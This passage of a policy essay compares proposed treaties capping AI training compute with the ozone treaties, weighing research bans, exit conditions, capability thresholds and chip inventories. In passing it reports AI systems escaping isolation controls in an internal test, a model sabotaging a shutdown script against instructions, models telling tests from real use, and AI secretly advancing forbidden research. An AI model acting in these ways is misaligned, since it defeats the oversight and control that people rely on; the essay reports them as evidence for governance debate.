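A division of the technical body would sort this research into a controlled category, which it would monitor, and a banned category. States could not fund, host, teach or publish banned research. Work on specific applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain legal.

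Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" and that their agreement would forgo useful AI, hurt industry and give up the American lead. They answer that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would justify these losses, and that the restrictions can be narrow enough to do negligible damage outside AI. The first answer will persuade only readers who accept something like that estimate of the risk. The second is doubtful, because they acknowledge in the draft's commentary that some processes used for AI chips also produce smartphone chips, so a ban on better manufacturing could slow progress in ordinary electronics. The line between general and specific research is also hard to draw, since a more efficient way to train a medical model may work just as well for a general one.

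Research is also harder to detect than training. A large training run needs thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, while developing a new algorithm may take only a few people and little equipment. The paper argues that few people have the necessary skills. It estimates that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to the most advanced work. Governments could interview these people, keep track of where they work, place auditors in high-risk organisations and offer asylum to whistleblowers. Most researchers want a legal job, so a ban on funding and publication would stop many of them without any policing. Approved training runs would provide another check, because a method not on the permitted list would suggest that someone had done forbidden research.

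These measures would work best on large organisations. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and Scher and colleagues admit that a handful of researchers with ordinary hardware could develop an alternative to deep learning unnoticed. Such a discovery would also weaken the ceiling most. A research ban would probably be better at slowing average progress than at preventing a rare breakthrough.

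A ban that only slowed progress would still be useful. If it stretched each threefold improvement from one year to two, matching the capability of a 10²⁴ FLOP run with only 10²² FLOP would take more than eight years instead of a little over four. Governments would have twice as long to notice the ceiling eroding and agree on a response. Research would have to stop completely only if the ceiling could never change, and the draft lets the technical body revise its thresholds, including by temporary emergency decision. The body would test models from approved runs to see whether capabilities at a given level of compute were rising.

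Two gaps remain even if every researcher obeys. First, the list of permitted techniques covers only methods that change a model's parameters. It leaves out better prompting, which Miotti and Wasil saw as a reason to lower their ceiling, and the technical body could only watch for gains from prompting through its tests. Second, AI systems may do the forbidden research themselves. The draft allows existing models to keep running on the assumption, dated August 2025, that they could not do much to bring superintelligence closer. MIRI had already heard anecdotal evidence that AI was speeding up development inside companies. This assumption becomes less safe with every generation of models trained before a treaty starts, because a model that can improve algorithms could do so without an illegal training run and without colleagues who might report the work.

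Some people will object to the surveillance itself, because tracking scientists and gathering chips in state-monitored buildings would be useful to an authoritarian government. Scher and colleagues respond that the present course is worse, because a company that built a controllable superintelligence could leave between one and ten people in charge of the most powerful technology in the world. This argument depends on how likely somebody is to build one soon. The legal position is also uncertain. Their main American precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes certain information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone thinks of it. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether that is constitutional, because the government dropped a 1979 case against *The Progressive*, which wanted to publish the secret of the hydrogen bomb. Scher and colleagues caution that a precedent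 shows that a measure is feasible, not that it will succeed.

### When the ceiling could rise

Scher and colleagues propose an agreement of unlimited duration. They suggest lifting the restrictions once research on alignment, or making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend, has a years-long record of success and experts agree that its methods work for superintelligence. They would also want strong controls on misuse and a single, globally monitored project to continue development. They leave the details open and want governments to prepare for a halt lasting decades. In their view, a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough.

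*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines how states might agree to end a ceiling. Lennart Finke, a researcher at ETH Zürich, defines a "relaxation condition" as one that, once met, allows the ceiling to be raised. He assumes that China and the members of NATO sign, that some less advanced states stay outside, and that no signatory can switch off another's chips. Under these assumptions, states would comply mainly out of fear for their reputation.

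He first looked at how earlier treaties end. Besides those in the table, he covered the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which North Korea withdrew from, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which the United States withdrew from.

| Treaty | How a party can leave or the treaty can end | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | After about 14 years, any party may end it with two years' notice | Japan gave notice |
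| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | No end date; three months' notice | Nobody has left |
| Vienna Convention and Montreal Protocol (1985, 1987) | After four years, one year's notice | Nobody has left |
| START nuclear arms treaty (1991) | Ends after 15 years unless extended by five; six months' notice | Later treaties replaced it |
| Paris Agreement on climate change (2015) | After three years, one year's notice | The United States gave notice twice |
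| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | No end date; 12 months' notice | Nobody has left |

None of these treaties has a test for deciding that its purpose has been achieved and its limits can be lifted, and most never needed one. The Montreal Protocol's cuts can be permanent because CFCs will always harm ozone. Supporters of an AI ceiling, however, mostly hope that advanced AI can one day be made safe, and a state that gives up large benefits in the meantime will want to know how it will regain them.

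Finke judges possible conditions by four criteria. Accuracy is whether meeting the condition shows that the danger has passed, even when companies try to meet it with little effort or opponents of AI try to block it. Verifiability is whether everyone can tell that the condition has been met. Preservation of sovereignty is whether a state that changes its mind can withdraw. Precedent is whether similar conditions have worked before. He ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent, assuming that the signatories fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s. His scores are as follows.

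| Condition for raising the ceiling | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None; all parties must consent | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal for extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Creation of a global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
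| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Deciding the condition later | Not scored | Not scored | High | Medium |

The scores are one researcher's judgement, and some don't fully match his own discussion. Finke gives the absence of incidents a medium score for accuracy and a high one for verifiability, but he also raises three problems that are reasons to score it lower on both. A quiet period under the ceiling might be little evidence of safety without it, it can be unclear whether an AI system or its user caused an accident, and an opponent could stage incidents to keep the ceiling in place.

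Preparedness, which covers both safety research and society's ability to cope with powerful AI, is the only condition with a high score for accuracy, but it is hard to turn into a test. Finke describes an experiment in which testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system give harmful answers, and none of them succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to anyone, several people did so within five days. A treaty that used the first result as its condition would have raised the ceiling because of a defence that was soon broken.

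### Restricting first and settling the exit later

Since nobody can yet write a good condition for relaxing the ceiling, Finke would impose the ceiling first and set the condition later. His agreement would run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose relaxation conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. These conditions would need the parties' approval. If the parties could not agree by the end of the fifth year, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A state could withdraw because of extraordinary events if it gave four months' notice.

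Finke takes this two-stage design from the ozone treaties but reverses the order. He argues that governments had time to begin with research alone at Vienna because ozone depletion was slow and roughly linear, whereas AI progress is fast and exponential. Two years passed between the Vienna Convention and the Montreal Protocol. With threefold yearly progress, each FLOP would become nine times as effective in that time, before counting any growth in the size of training runs. He therefore proposes applying the limits from the first day and deferring only the decision on how to loosen them. Governments could also see how the restrictions affect safety research, which should help them choose a realistic condition for loosening the limits.

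This reversal has a drawback. Joining the Vienna Convention required little of governments, but Finke's signatories would have to accept the most burdensome part first, without knowing what would end it. Scher and colleagues sketch a more gradual route, in which the United States and China begin by sharing information, warn each other of large training runs and test inspection methods before they negotiate limits. This resembles the path from Vienna to Montreal, and Finke's point about speed is an argument against it.

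A more basic problem is that the agreement Finke analyses does not ban research, and he expects algorithms and data to keep improving under the ceiling. If they improve threefold a year, the largest legal run after five years would be as effective as a run 243 times its size at the start. A constant ceiling with a fixed term would thus become much looser in effect long before the new organisation had finished its work. To keep the limit equally strict for five years, the parties would need either MIRI's limits on research or Miotti and Wasil's falling ceiling.

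The two proposals also differ in what happens when states cannot agree. Under Finke's proposal, extending the ceiling requires consent, so a deadlock ends it, and a state that wants to be free of it only has to wait. Finke gives fixed time limits a low score for accuracy, partly because companies that expect the limit to lapse can spend its last years preparing to race. Under MIRI's draft, changing the ceiling requires the consent of both the United States and China, so a deadlock leaves it in place, and one anxious or self-interested government could keep it there after the danger had passed. Which failure is worse depends on how dangerous AI is, but people who take the risk seriously enough to want a ceiling should prefer one that might last too long over one that might end too soon.

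Finke would let members withdraw on four months' notice, in case a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips to train at the ceiling and starts to build a data centre. The fastest such construction so far took around four months, so members could leave in time to stay ahead. That notice period is short by the standards of international law, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in a study he cites. He would drop the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up.

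Scher and colleagues worry more about members who leave. Their proposal requires 12 months' notice, and the departing state must give up or disable its large groups of chips before leaving. By their figures, 100,000 H100-equivalents can perform 10²⁴ operations in under three hours. A state that kept its data centres could therefore exceed the ceiling on its first day outside the treaty, and four months' warning would leave the others little time to respond except by racing.

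### How many models a fixed threshold catches

Regulators may also want to raise a threshold to limit their workload. A threshold fixed in FLOP covers more models every year as AI companies buy more chips. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many. They assumed that the compute available for AI would grow about 4.1-fold a year and that developers would spend 30 to 40 per cent of it on training models for release. They then divided that training compute among large and small models in the proportions seen between 2017 and 2023. Their forecast ranges are meant to have a 90 per cent chance of containing the true number.

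| End of year | Models above 10²⁵ FLOP (median and range) | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP (median and range) |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

The EU's threshold for systemic risk is 10²⁵ FLOP. The forecast of models above it is only a rough guide to the EU's caseload, because some will never be sold in Europe, while companies that modify others' models may add to the total. Still, an office that supervised a couple of dozen models in 2024 could face well over a hundred by 2028. The two main responses Kumar and Manning see are narrowing the scope, or hiring more staff and lightening the duties for less risky models. They also consider a threshold that moves with the largest training run to date. Setting it at a tenth of that run's compute would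 cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028.

This kind of threshold rises to keep the workload steady, which is the opposite of what Miotti and Wasil want. A regulator who stopped supervising smaller models to save time would be doing so just as better algorithms made those models more powerful.

A ban creates less paperwork than a reporting rule because there are no legal models above the ceiling to supervise. Most of the work is in monitoring the band below it. Under the MIRI draft, American and Chinese inspectors would visit every training run between 10²² FLOP and the ceiling of 10²⁴. At the end of 2023, the database that Kumar and Manning used listed 35 models between 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP and 19 above 10²⁴. It includes only notable models, so it misses many small ones. Developers barred from training larger models would also move into the band. Overworked inspectors would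 probably press for a higher monitoring threshold well before anyone reconsidered the ceiling.

The forecast has had only a weak test so far. Its median of 23 models for the end of 2024 is close to the 24 that Epoch AI had recorded, and its ranges contain the actual counts for 2020 to 2023. However, a good fit to those years was likely because Kumar and Manning built the model from 2017 to 2023 data and set its largest 2024 run to the real figure. In April 2025, Epoch AI's count was about 30, just below the forecast range for the end of that year, with eight months to go. The end of 2026 will offer a proper test, since a total below 51 or above 119 would fall outside the forecast range.

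## The case against limiting AI by quantity of compute

Both kinds of ceiling rest on the assumptions that training compute is a good enough guide to danger and that governments should hold AI development back when the danger is great. Critics have attacked both. Some would keep limits on AI but base them on tests of what a model can do, while others think any international limit would help the wrong countries.

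### Whether compute is a guide to risk

The computer scientist Sara Hooker published an early and detailed critique, *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She called the thresholds in Biden's executive order and the EU's AI Act "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Her objections matter even more for a ceiling, because a badly placed ceiling stops a developer from building a model, whereas a badly placed reporting threshold only adds some paperwork.

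Hooker points out that small models have been overtaking large ones. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models, the best daily scores for models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from an average of 39 per cent to 77 per cent in two years. Meta's Llama-3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters, easily beat Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion. Hooker attributes such results to cleaner data, better training methods and the use of strong models to teach weaker ones.

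Training compute, however, depends on the amount of training data as well as the number of parameters. Meta trained Llama-3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon 180B's developers used 3.5 trillion. At six operations per parameter per token, Llama-3 8B took about 7 × 10²³ FLOP and Falcon 180B about 4 × 10²⁴. Falcon 180B had 22 times the parameters but used only about five times the compute. Even so, a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP would have banned Falcon 180B, the weaker model, and allowed Llama-3 8B. Newer methods, which supporters of a falling ceiling could cite in reply, explain only part of the gap. Llama-3 8B came out seven months later, and at one doubling of efficiency every nine months, that accounts for a factor of only 1.7. Either Falcon 180B was unusually inefficient or the average rate is a poor guide to particular models.

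Hooker also doubts that anyone can identify the amount of compute at which models become dangerous. Researchers often derive scaling laws from fewer than 100 models. Code generation has improved predictably across ten orders of magnitude of compute, but many other skills have improved erratically. She found no official justification for choosing 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP over any other number. Within a year of the executive order, a model called xTrimoPGLM had exceeded the order's separate threshold for biology models about sixfold without appearing much riskier than its predecessors. Developers could also avoid that threshold by keeping biological data below half of the training set.

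Later work has supported her on several points. She warned that thresholds ignore the computing a model does when it answers, and *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) concludes that extra inference could make a model trained below a threshold as capable as those above it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) discusses her critique and describes algorithmic progress as the most widely discussed threat to compute rules. Kumar and Manning expect many models to exceed the American threshold by the end of 2026, which fits her warning that a threshold set too low will catch too many models. Their forecast also suggests that one of her complaints is out of date. No model in use met the threshold when she wrote, and she feared that it would have no practical effect.

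Hooker's remedy is a threshold that adjusts automatically. Regulators would score each year's models on an index of several measures, of which compute might be one, and audit the top 5 to 10 per cent. She compares this to the EU's poverty line, which is set at 60 per cent of median income and so rises and falls with incomes. Auditors would get a predictable number of cases, but a percentile would not work as a ceiling. If developers released 200 models in a year, a 5 per cent rule would select ten, and it would select ten from the next year's 200 even if every model had become far more dangerous.

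Defenders of compute thresholds concede much of this. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) describes compute as the most suitable metric at present for finding models that deserve scrutiny, but also calls it "one tool among many". On this view, a threshold is only a first filter, and an evaluator can clear a model that crosses it.

That reply works better for a reporting threshold than for a ceiling, which has no second stage. A developer who exceeds the ceiling without an exemption has broken the treaty, even if the model is harmless. Defenders of a ceiling must therefore argue instead that no model below it is catastrophically dangerous. This could be true even if compute is a poor measure of risk for individual models. A model below the ceiling that could design a pandemic virus would refute the claim, but one that only beats a larger model on a leaderboard would not.

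### Rules based on what a model can do

If the worry is about particular abilities, the law could address them directly by setting capability thresholds, which are levels of a dangerous ability at which a developer must add safeguards or stop. AI companies already use such thresholds in their voluntary safety policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, found them in nine of the twelve policies then published, and conditions for halting development in eight. The thresholds most often cover cyberattacks, the automation of AI research and help with biological weapons.

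One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a model that could significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons. Another is a doubling of the pace of AI progress that plausibly comes from AI doing the research. In Anthropic's example, if compute and algorithmic efficiency each grew threefold a year, effective compute would normally grow ninefold, so twice the pace would mean about 81-fold growth in a year. Even a capability threshold can therefore end up being measured in effective compute.

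Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model with a "High" capability needs safeguards before release, and one with a "Critical" capability also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the company's first Critical model, which could find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

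Some writers who compare AI with environmental problems want to give such thresholds legal force. Josephine Schwab, who has written on the subject for both AI safety and climate readers, proposes them as gates that a model must pass before deployment. She argues that the Montreal Protocol worked because scientists gave policymakers specific, measurable indicators. However, the treaty's method suggests limiting inputs, since the parties restricted tonnes of chemicals at factories and borders, where governments could count them before they did any harm. Testing a finished model is more like scientists' measurements of the ozone hole than like those limits.

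The World Economic Forum's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026) draws on climate policy to reach the opposite conclusion from Schwab's. It argues that carbon markets created useful incentives without perfect control because they had a measurable unit and clear monitoring rules. It proposes risk-weighted permits for AI compute.

The standard objection to capability thresholds is that nobody can test a model before it exists. Checking a model only before deployment can be too late. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes an internal cybersecurity test in which the company's models, running with reduced safeguards, got past the controls meant to isolate them. The models compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A rule that applied only at release would not have covered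 the test.

Supporters of capability thresholds can answer that developers don't have to wait until training ends to test a model. METR found that company policies typically schedule evaluations during training as well as before and after deployment. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* recommends requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) continues. Developers can also pause a run partway. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards, and that its new monitoring would increase the compute needed for the work it covered by about 20 per cent.

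This answer addresses the timing but not what the tests can establish. Anthropic (2026) reported after two and a half years that its capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. It supported a laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the end.

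*Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI They Cannot Access* (Bello, 2026) gives further examples. Researchers at Fudan University found that models from Meta and Alibaba had crossed a "red line" for copying themselves, but the Shanghai AI Laboratory later tested the same models and found that they had not. Models can increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so tests may miss a dangerous ability. Companies can also change their own thresholds. In April 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that a new model met its weapons threshold on "a very literal reading", but said the model did not reach the level of risk the threshold was intended to capture. It rewrote the threshold in May.

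Competition adds to the pressure. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next capability level. The company has since separated what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, because it argues that a lone pause could let the least careful developers set the pace. That is a reason for common rules, and governments have shown some interest. Bello reports that signatories from 29 countries and the European Commission have backed a Finnish and Norwegian call for an institution that would convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold. She objects that states must agree on how to define the threshold before they can respond to it together.

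OpenAI has suggested one way to define it. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of agreed limits. They would judge when a model had reached a limit partly by its perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts text. Perplexity is another form of the loss used in scaling laws. Unlike a FLOP limit, a perplexity limit would keep pace with algorithmic progress without revision, because a developer with better algorithms would reach the same perplexity with less compute. It would still miss gains from extra inference, and MIRI's objection that nobody knows which loss corresponds to a dangerous ability also applies.

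Regulators and companies combine compute thresholds with capability thresholds. The EU's code of practice asks developers of models above the 10²⁵ threshold to define risk tiers by capability. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* follows the compute thresholds in law, while its Preparedness Framework does not depend on them. *Training Compute Thresholds* calls the debate over which kind is better "misguided" because capability thresholds supplement compute thresholds. Under a treaty, an inspector can count chips without seeing the model, but a capability test requires a state to give a rival access to its most valuable systems.

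### The security case against an AI treaty

Michaela Dodge, a scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy in the United States, and Michael Hochberg, a physicist who has founded semiconductor companies, oppose any treaty limiting AI, whether by compute or by another measure. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* that the United States and China want different world orders, and that AI will increase the power of whichever country leads in it. In their view, American law would hold American companies to a treaty, but the Chinese Communist Party could ignore it at home, so equal limits would in practice bind only the United States. They also argue that China has a reason to favour rules that slow everyone else, because it is behind in leading models and chips.

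Opponents of compute limits cite two precedents for cheating. Germany violated the Treaty of Versailles, and the other powers knew but lacked the will to enforce it. The Soviet Union had a poor record of complying with arms agreements, while American institutions ruled out cheating by the United States. The side that complied also learned less about the restricted weapons, because only the side that cheated kept developing them.

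Dodge and Hochberg also argue that AI does not suit arms control, which works by counting and capping weapons. The same model can draft a lawyer's brief and write phishing emails, and an inspector would notice nothing. International cooperation may even spread the technology it is supposed to contain. Under President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme, countries shared nuclear technology and training for civilian purposes, and some of it ended up in weapons programmes. Dodge and Hochberg want the United States to deny chips, chipmaking tools, cloud services and expertise to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and to develop AI as fast as possible.

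A serious problem with a compute ceiling is that a country that complies risks falling behind one that cheats. If one power kept to 10²⁴ FLOP while another secretly trained a model with a thousand times as much, the first might not find out until it was too late to catch up. Fear of this could keep a government from signing even if its rival meant to comply, especially since states have no substitute for advanced AI.

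The weakest part of Dodge and Hochberg's case is the claim that compute cannot be subject to "inspections or ceilings". Their policy depends on governments being able to find, trace and withhold chips, and they cite *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which argues that governments can detect, measure and withhold compute. If American officials can track chips in a country that is trying to hide them, inspectors whom that country has admitted should find it easier. The middle of the article, which contains most of the argument about inspection, asserts more than it demonstrates. Dodge and Hochberg disclose that Anthropic's Claude largely wrote that part.

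Critics of compute limits report that Singapore charged three men over servers containing restricted NVIDIA chips, and that at least eleven Chinese entities sought access to such chips through cloud services. Export controls can still work despite leaks of that size, which may barely change who leads in AI. But a single hidden training run would break a compute ceiling. By the MIRI draft's figures, 64 H100s could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in six months. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP in the same time would take 6,400 H100s, which are much harder to hide. The danger from cheating therefore depends on how far the ceiling is below the amount of compute that is actually dangerous, and algorithmic progress narrows that margin every year.

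Dodge and Hochberg also assume, when they advise building quickly, that the main danger is a stronger rival, whereas supporters of a ceiling mostly fear a system that nobody controls. Yet they cite evidence for that fear, a 2025 experiment by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs, and in seven of 100 even after an explicit instruction to allow the shutdown. They take this as a reason to stop the technology from spreading to adversaries, but it is equally a reason for the leading country to slow down. Their case is therefore more persuasive to readers who think loss of control is unlikely.

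### Objections to any ceiling and objections to dated cuts

Hooker's evidence is strongest against a schedule of cuts with fixed dates. Negotiators who wrote such cuts into a treaty would have to forecast, years ahead, how much compute a dangerous model will need. Two models released seven months apart can differ by much more than the average trend predicts, and Hooker notes that a new architecture could make any existing threshold irrelevant. A ceiling that a technical body can revise does not require such a forecast. The case for capability tests also favors a revisable ceiling, since the body could use test results to decide when to make a cut. But Anthropic's experience suggests that the results will often be unclear, and a body that waited for certainty would cut too late.

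A revisable ceiling would also fail if training compute stopped limiting what a model can do. If longer inference or training on a stronger model's answers made small models dangerous, the parties could lower the ceiling only until it reached the level of ordinary computers. Hooker's examples show small models becoming more capable, but none of those models had the abilities that treaty drafters fear.

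Dodge and Hochberg's objection applies to a constant ceiling as much as to a falling one. If China would cheat and inspectors could not catch it, both would fail. A treaty based on capability thresholds would also fail, and probably sooner, because a government can hide a test result more easily than a data centre.

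## What would be counted and frozen

A treaty that limits compute has to specify what governments will count. The Montreal Protocol counts each country's new supply of a chemical over twelve months. A compute treaty could similarly limit how much training a country does in a year, or how many AI chips it buys. It could instead limit the size of a single training run, as Miotti and Wasil's draft and the MIRI draft do, or the number of chips a country has installed. Neither draft uses baselines, so the baselines and freezes in this table are inferences from the ozone rules.

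| What the treaty limits | Baseline | Freeze | What remains uncontrolled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest single training run | FLOP in the largest run of the baseline year | No run may be larger | Number of runs; inference |
| A country's yearly training compute | FLOP in all its training that year | The total may not rise | Size of any one run; inference; use of models trained abroad |
| A country's yearly purchases of AI chips | Chips made plus imports minus exports, in H100-equivalents | Purchases may not rise | Chips it already has; what owners do with chips; chips rented abroad |
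| A country's installed AI chips | H100-equivalents in the country on a set date | New chips may only replace old ones | What owners do with chips; chips rented abroad |

Arms control agreements have limited both single events and stocks. Scher and colleagues compare their ceiling to the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited each American or Soviet underground nuclear test to 150 kilotons. Under the 1972 SALT I agreement, the two countries froze their numbers of strategic missile launchers.

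National baselines would make little sense for single training runs. If one country's largest run was 10²⁶ FLOP and another's was 10²³, a freeze would let the first country keep using a thousand times as much compute per run as the second.

A limit on runs also depends on what counts as one run. Scher and colleagues allow up to 10²³ FLOP of further training on a finished model, but they apply this limit to each run separately. A developer might therefore exceed it in total by adding 5 × 10²² FLOP at a time. Inspectors could refuse, since they must approve every run above 10²² FLOP, but a clause that added up all the training on a model would be safer.

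The ozone treaty's consumption formula suits chips better than FLOP. Chips come from a few factories and pass through customs. A trained model is a file that anyone can copy across a border, so a country that halved its own training could keep using models trained elsewhere.

Chips are also easier to count than the computation done on them. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that there is no agreed standard for measuring training compute, and according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, existing rules rely on figures that developers report themselves. Cloud companies' billing records show how many chip-hours each customer used. Software has distinguished AI training from other work with 95 per cent accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it on customers who disguise their work. Tamper-resistant counters inside the chips would take 18 months to four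 years to develop and about four more years to become widespread.

These problems matter most for a limit on yearly training compute, because a government would have to add up every run, including failed experiments. To enforce a ceiling on single runs, it would only have to notice the large ones.

### Five hundred small runs or one large one

Suppose a country used 10²⁷ FLOP for training in the baseline year, and a treaty halves its allowance to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP a year. The country could comply with 500 runs of 10²⁴ FLOP, each at the limit in the MIRI draft, or with one run 500 times as large.

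The cut might not reduce the size of the country's largest model. If the country's largest run in the baseline year took 10²⁶ FLOP, a tenth of the total, it could still train a model with five times as much compute under the treaty by using its whole allowance on one run. It could also start a run late in one year, finish it early in the next and draw on both allowances, which would permit a run of 10²⁷ FLOP.

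A 50 per cent cut in CFCs has no such loophole, because the damage depends on the total tonnage. It makes little difference to the ozone layer whether a country's 45,000 weighted tonnes come from one factory or fifty. Halving the new supply halves the harm it can do, and a country that misses its target by 1 per cent does only a little extra damage.

Supporters of a compute ceiling fear a different kind of harm. Scher and colleagues write that a superintelligence "cannot be allowed to happen even once". They note that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty probably limited the number of nuclear states, but India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea still acquired weapons. A similar record for superintelligence would be a failure in their view, because they consider even one superintelligence as dangerous as a large nuclear war.

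Whether a cut in total compute helps depends on how risk grows with the size of a run. Suppose that each run has some small chance of causing a catastrophe. The country's total risk is then roughly the sum of those chances:

total risk ≈ p(C₁) + p(C₂) + … + p(Cₙ)

Here C is the compute used in each run and p(C) is the chance that a run of that size ends in catastrophe. If the chance is proportional to compute, 500 runs of 10²⁴ FLOP are as risky as one run of 5 × 10²⁶, and halving the country's total compute halves its risk, as with CFCs. But if the chance grows with the square of compute, the large run is 500 times as risky as the 500 small ones combined. The drafts assume an even steeper relationship, with almost no danger below some size and a great deal above it.

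This model is only an illustration, since nobody knows the true curve. It suggests that a limit on total compute would be a poor substitute for a ceiling on single runs unless risk rises roughly in proportion to compute. A limit on total compute could still be useful alongside the ceiling, because it would probably slow algorithmic progress. With a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, a country allowed 500 runs a year can try far more new training methods than one allowed 50.

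Some harms from AI do add up. Scher and colleagues also worry about mass unemployment and criminal misuse, which presumably grow with how much people use AI as well as with how capable it is. A limit on training would not cover inference, the computation done when people use a model. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a widely used model can consume several orders of magnitude more compute in answering users than in training. A limit on installed chips would cover both training and inference, but it would also restrict many harmless uses.

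### Chips already installed

The Montreal Protocol controls new supply, not the chemicals already inside equipment. UNEP's *Article 1* does not count recycled chemicals as production. Developing countries must end their consumption of hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), early replacements for CFCs that still harm ozone, in 2030. But until 2040 they may still use an average of 2.5 per cent of their baseline a year, mostly to service existing refrigerators, air conditioners and fire equipment.

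Scientists call the chemicals held in old equipment "banks", and these banks leak. Some of the equipment lasts for decades, as *Quantifying contributions of chlorofluorocarbon banks to emissions* notes, so emissions continue long after production ends. *Unfinished business after five decades of ozone-layer science and policy* describes the banks as a major gap in the treaty and estimates that leaks from old air conditioners, refrigerators and foams could delay the recovery of the ozone hole by up to six years. The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, adds in *Polluting the Protocol* (2024) that the treaty has never dealt with how to dispose of these chemicals. Despite this gap, the parties have phased out more than 99 per cent of the production of controlled ozone-depleting substances.

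The same gap would do more damage in a compute treaty because a chip can be used for one training run after another, whereas a kilogram of CFC-12 can leak only once. Old chips also become more useful as algorithms improve, while the CFCs in an old refrigerator don't become more harmful with age. The one advantage of chips is that they last only a few years.

Copying the ozone definitions word for word would leave many imported AI chips uncounted. Those definitions exclude substances contained in manufactured products, such as the CFC-12 in a refrigerator, and many AI chips cross borders already built into servers, which are also manufactured products.

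A limit on purchases would also take years to reduce the number of chips in use. Suppose a country's purchases double every year, from 10,000 H100-equivalents to 160,000 in the baseline year, and each chip works for five years. By the end of the baseline year, the country has 310,000 installed. The next table compares a freeze on purchases with an immediate 50 per cent cut.

| End of year | Installed chips if purchases freeze at 160,000 a year | Installed chips if purchases fall to 80,000 a year |
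|---|---|---|
| Baseline year | 310,000 | 310,000 |
| 1 | 460,000 | 380,000 |
| 2 | 600,000 | 440,000 |
| 3 | 720,000 | 480,000 |
| 4 | 800,000 | 480,000 |
| 5 | 800,000 | 400,000 |

After five years of buying half as many chips as before, the country has 29 per cent more than it started with. It bought few chips before the boom, so retiring them makes little difference at first. A limit on purchases would reduce the total sooner in an industry that had stopped growing.

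A limit on installed chips avoids this delay but restricts only the speed of training. About 32,000 H100s running at full speed for a year can perform 10²⁷ operations. If a treaty halved that number, the remaining 16,000 could complete the same run in two years. The extra year would give other governments more time to notice and object, but it would not stop the run.

For these reasons, Scher and colleagues combine a ceiling on single runs with an inventory of existing chips. Each state would have 120 days to move every group of more than 16 H100-equivalents into declared facilities and send the treaty's technical body a register of them. The state would then update the register at least every 90 days. A broken chip would count as a working one until the technical body certified its destruction. The Montreal Protocol likewise lets a country subtract destroyed chemicals from its production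 only if it destroyed them by an approved method.

The threshold of 16 is a compromise. *Article II*, an earlier version of MIRI's definitions, uses the same number. It appears on the website of the 2025 superintelligence book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and notes that 16 is twice what the book calls clearly safe. *Article II* counts only computing speed, while the November 2025 draft also counts memory, to make it harder to spread an illegal run across many small groups of chips.

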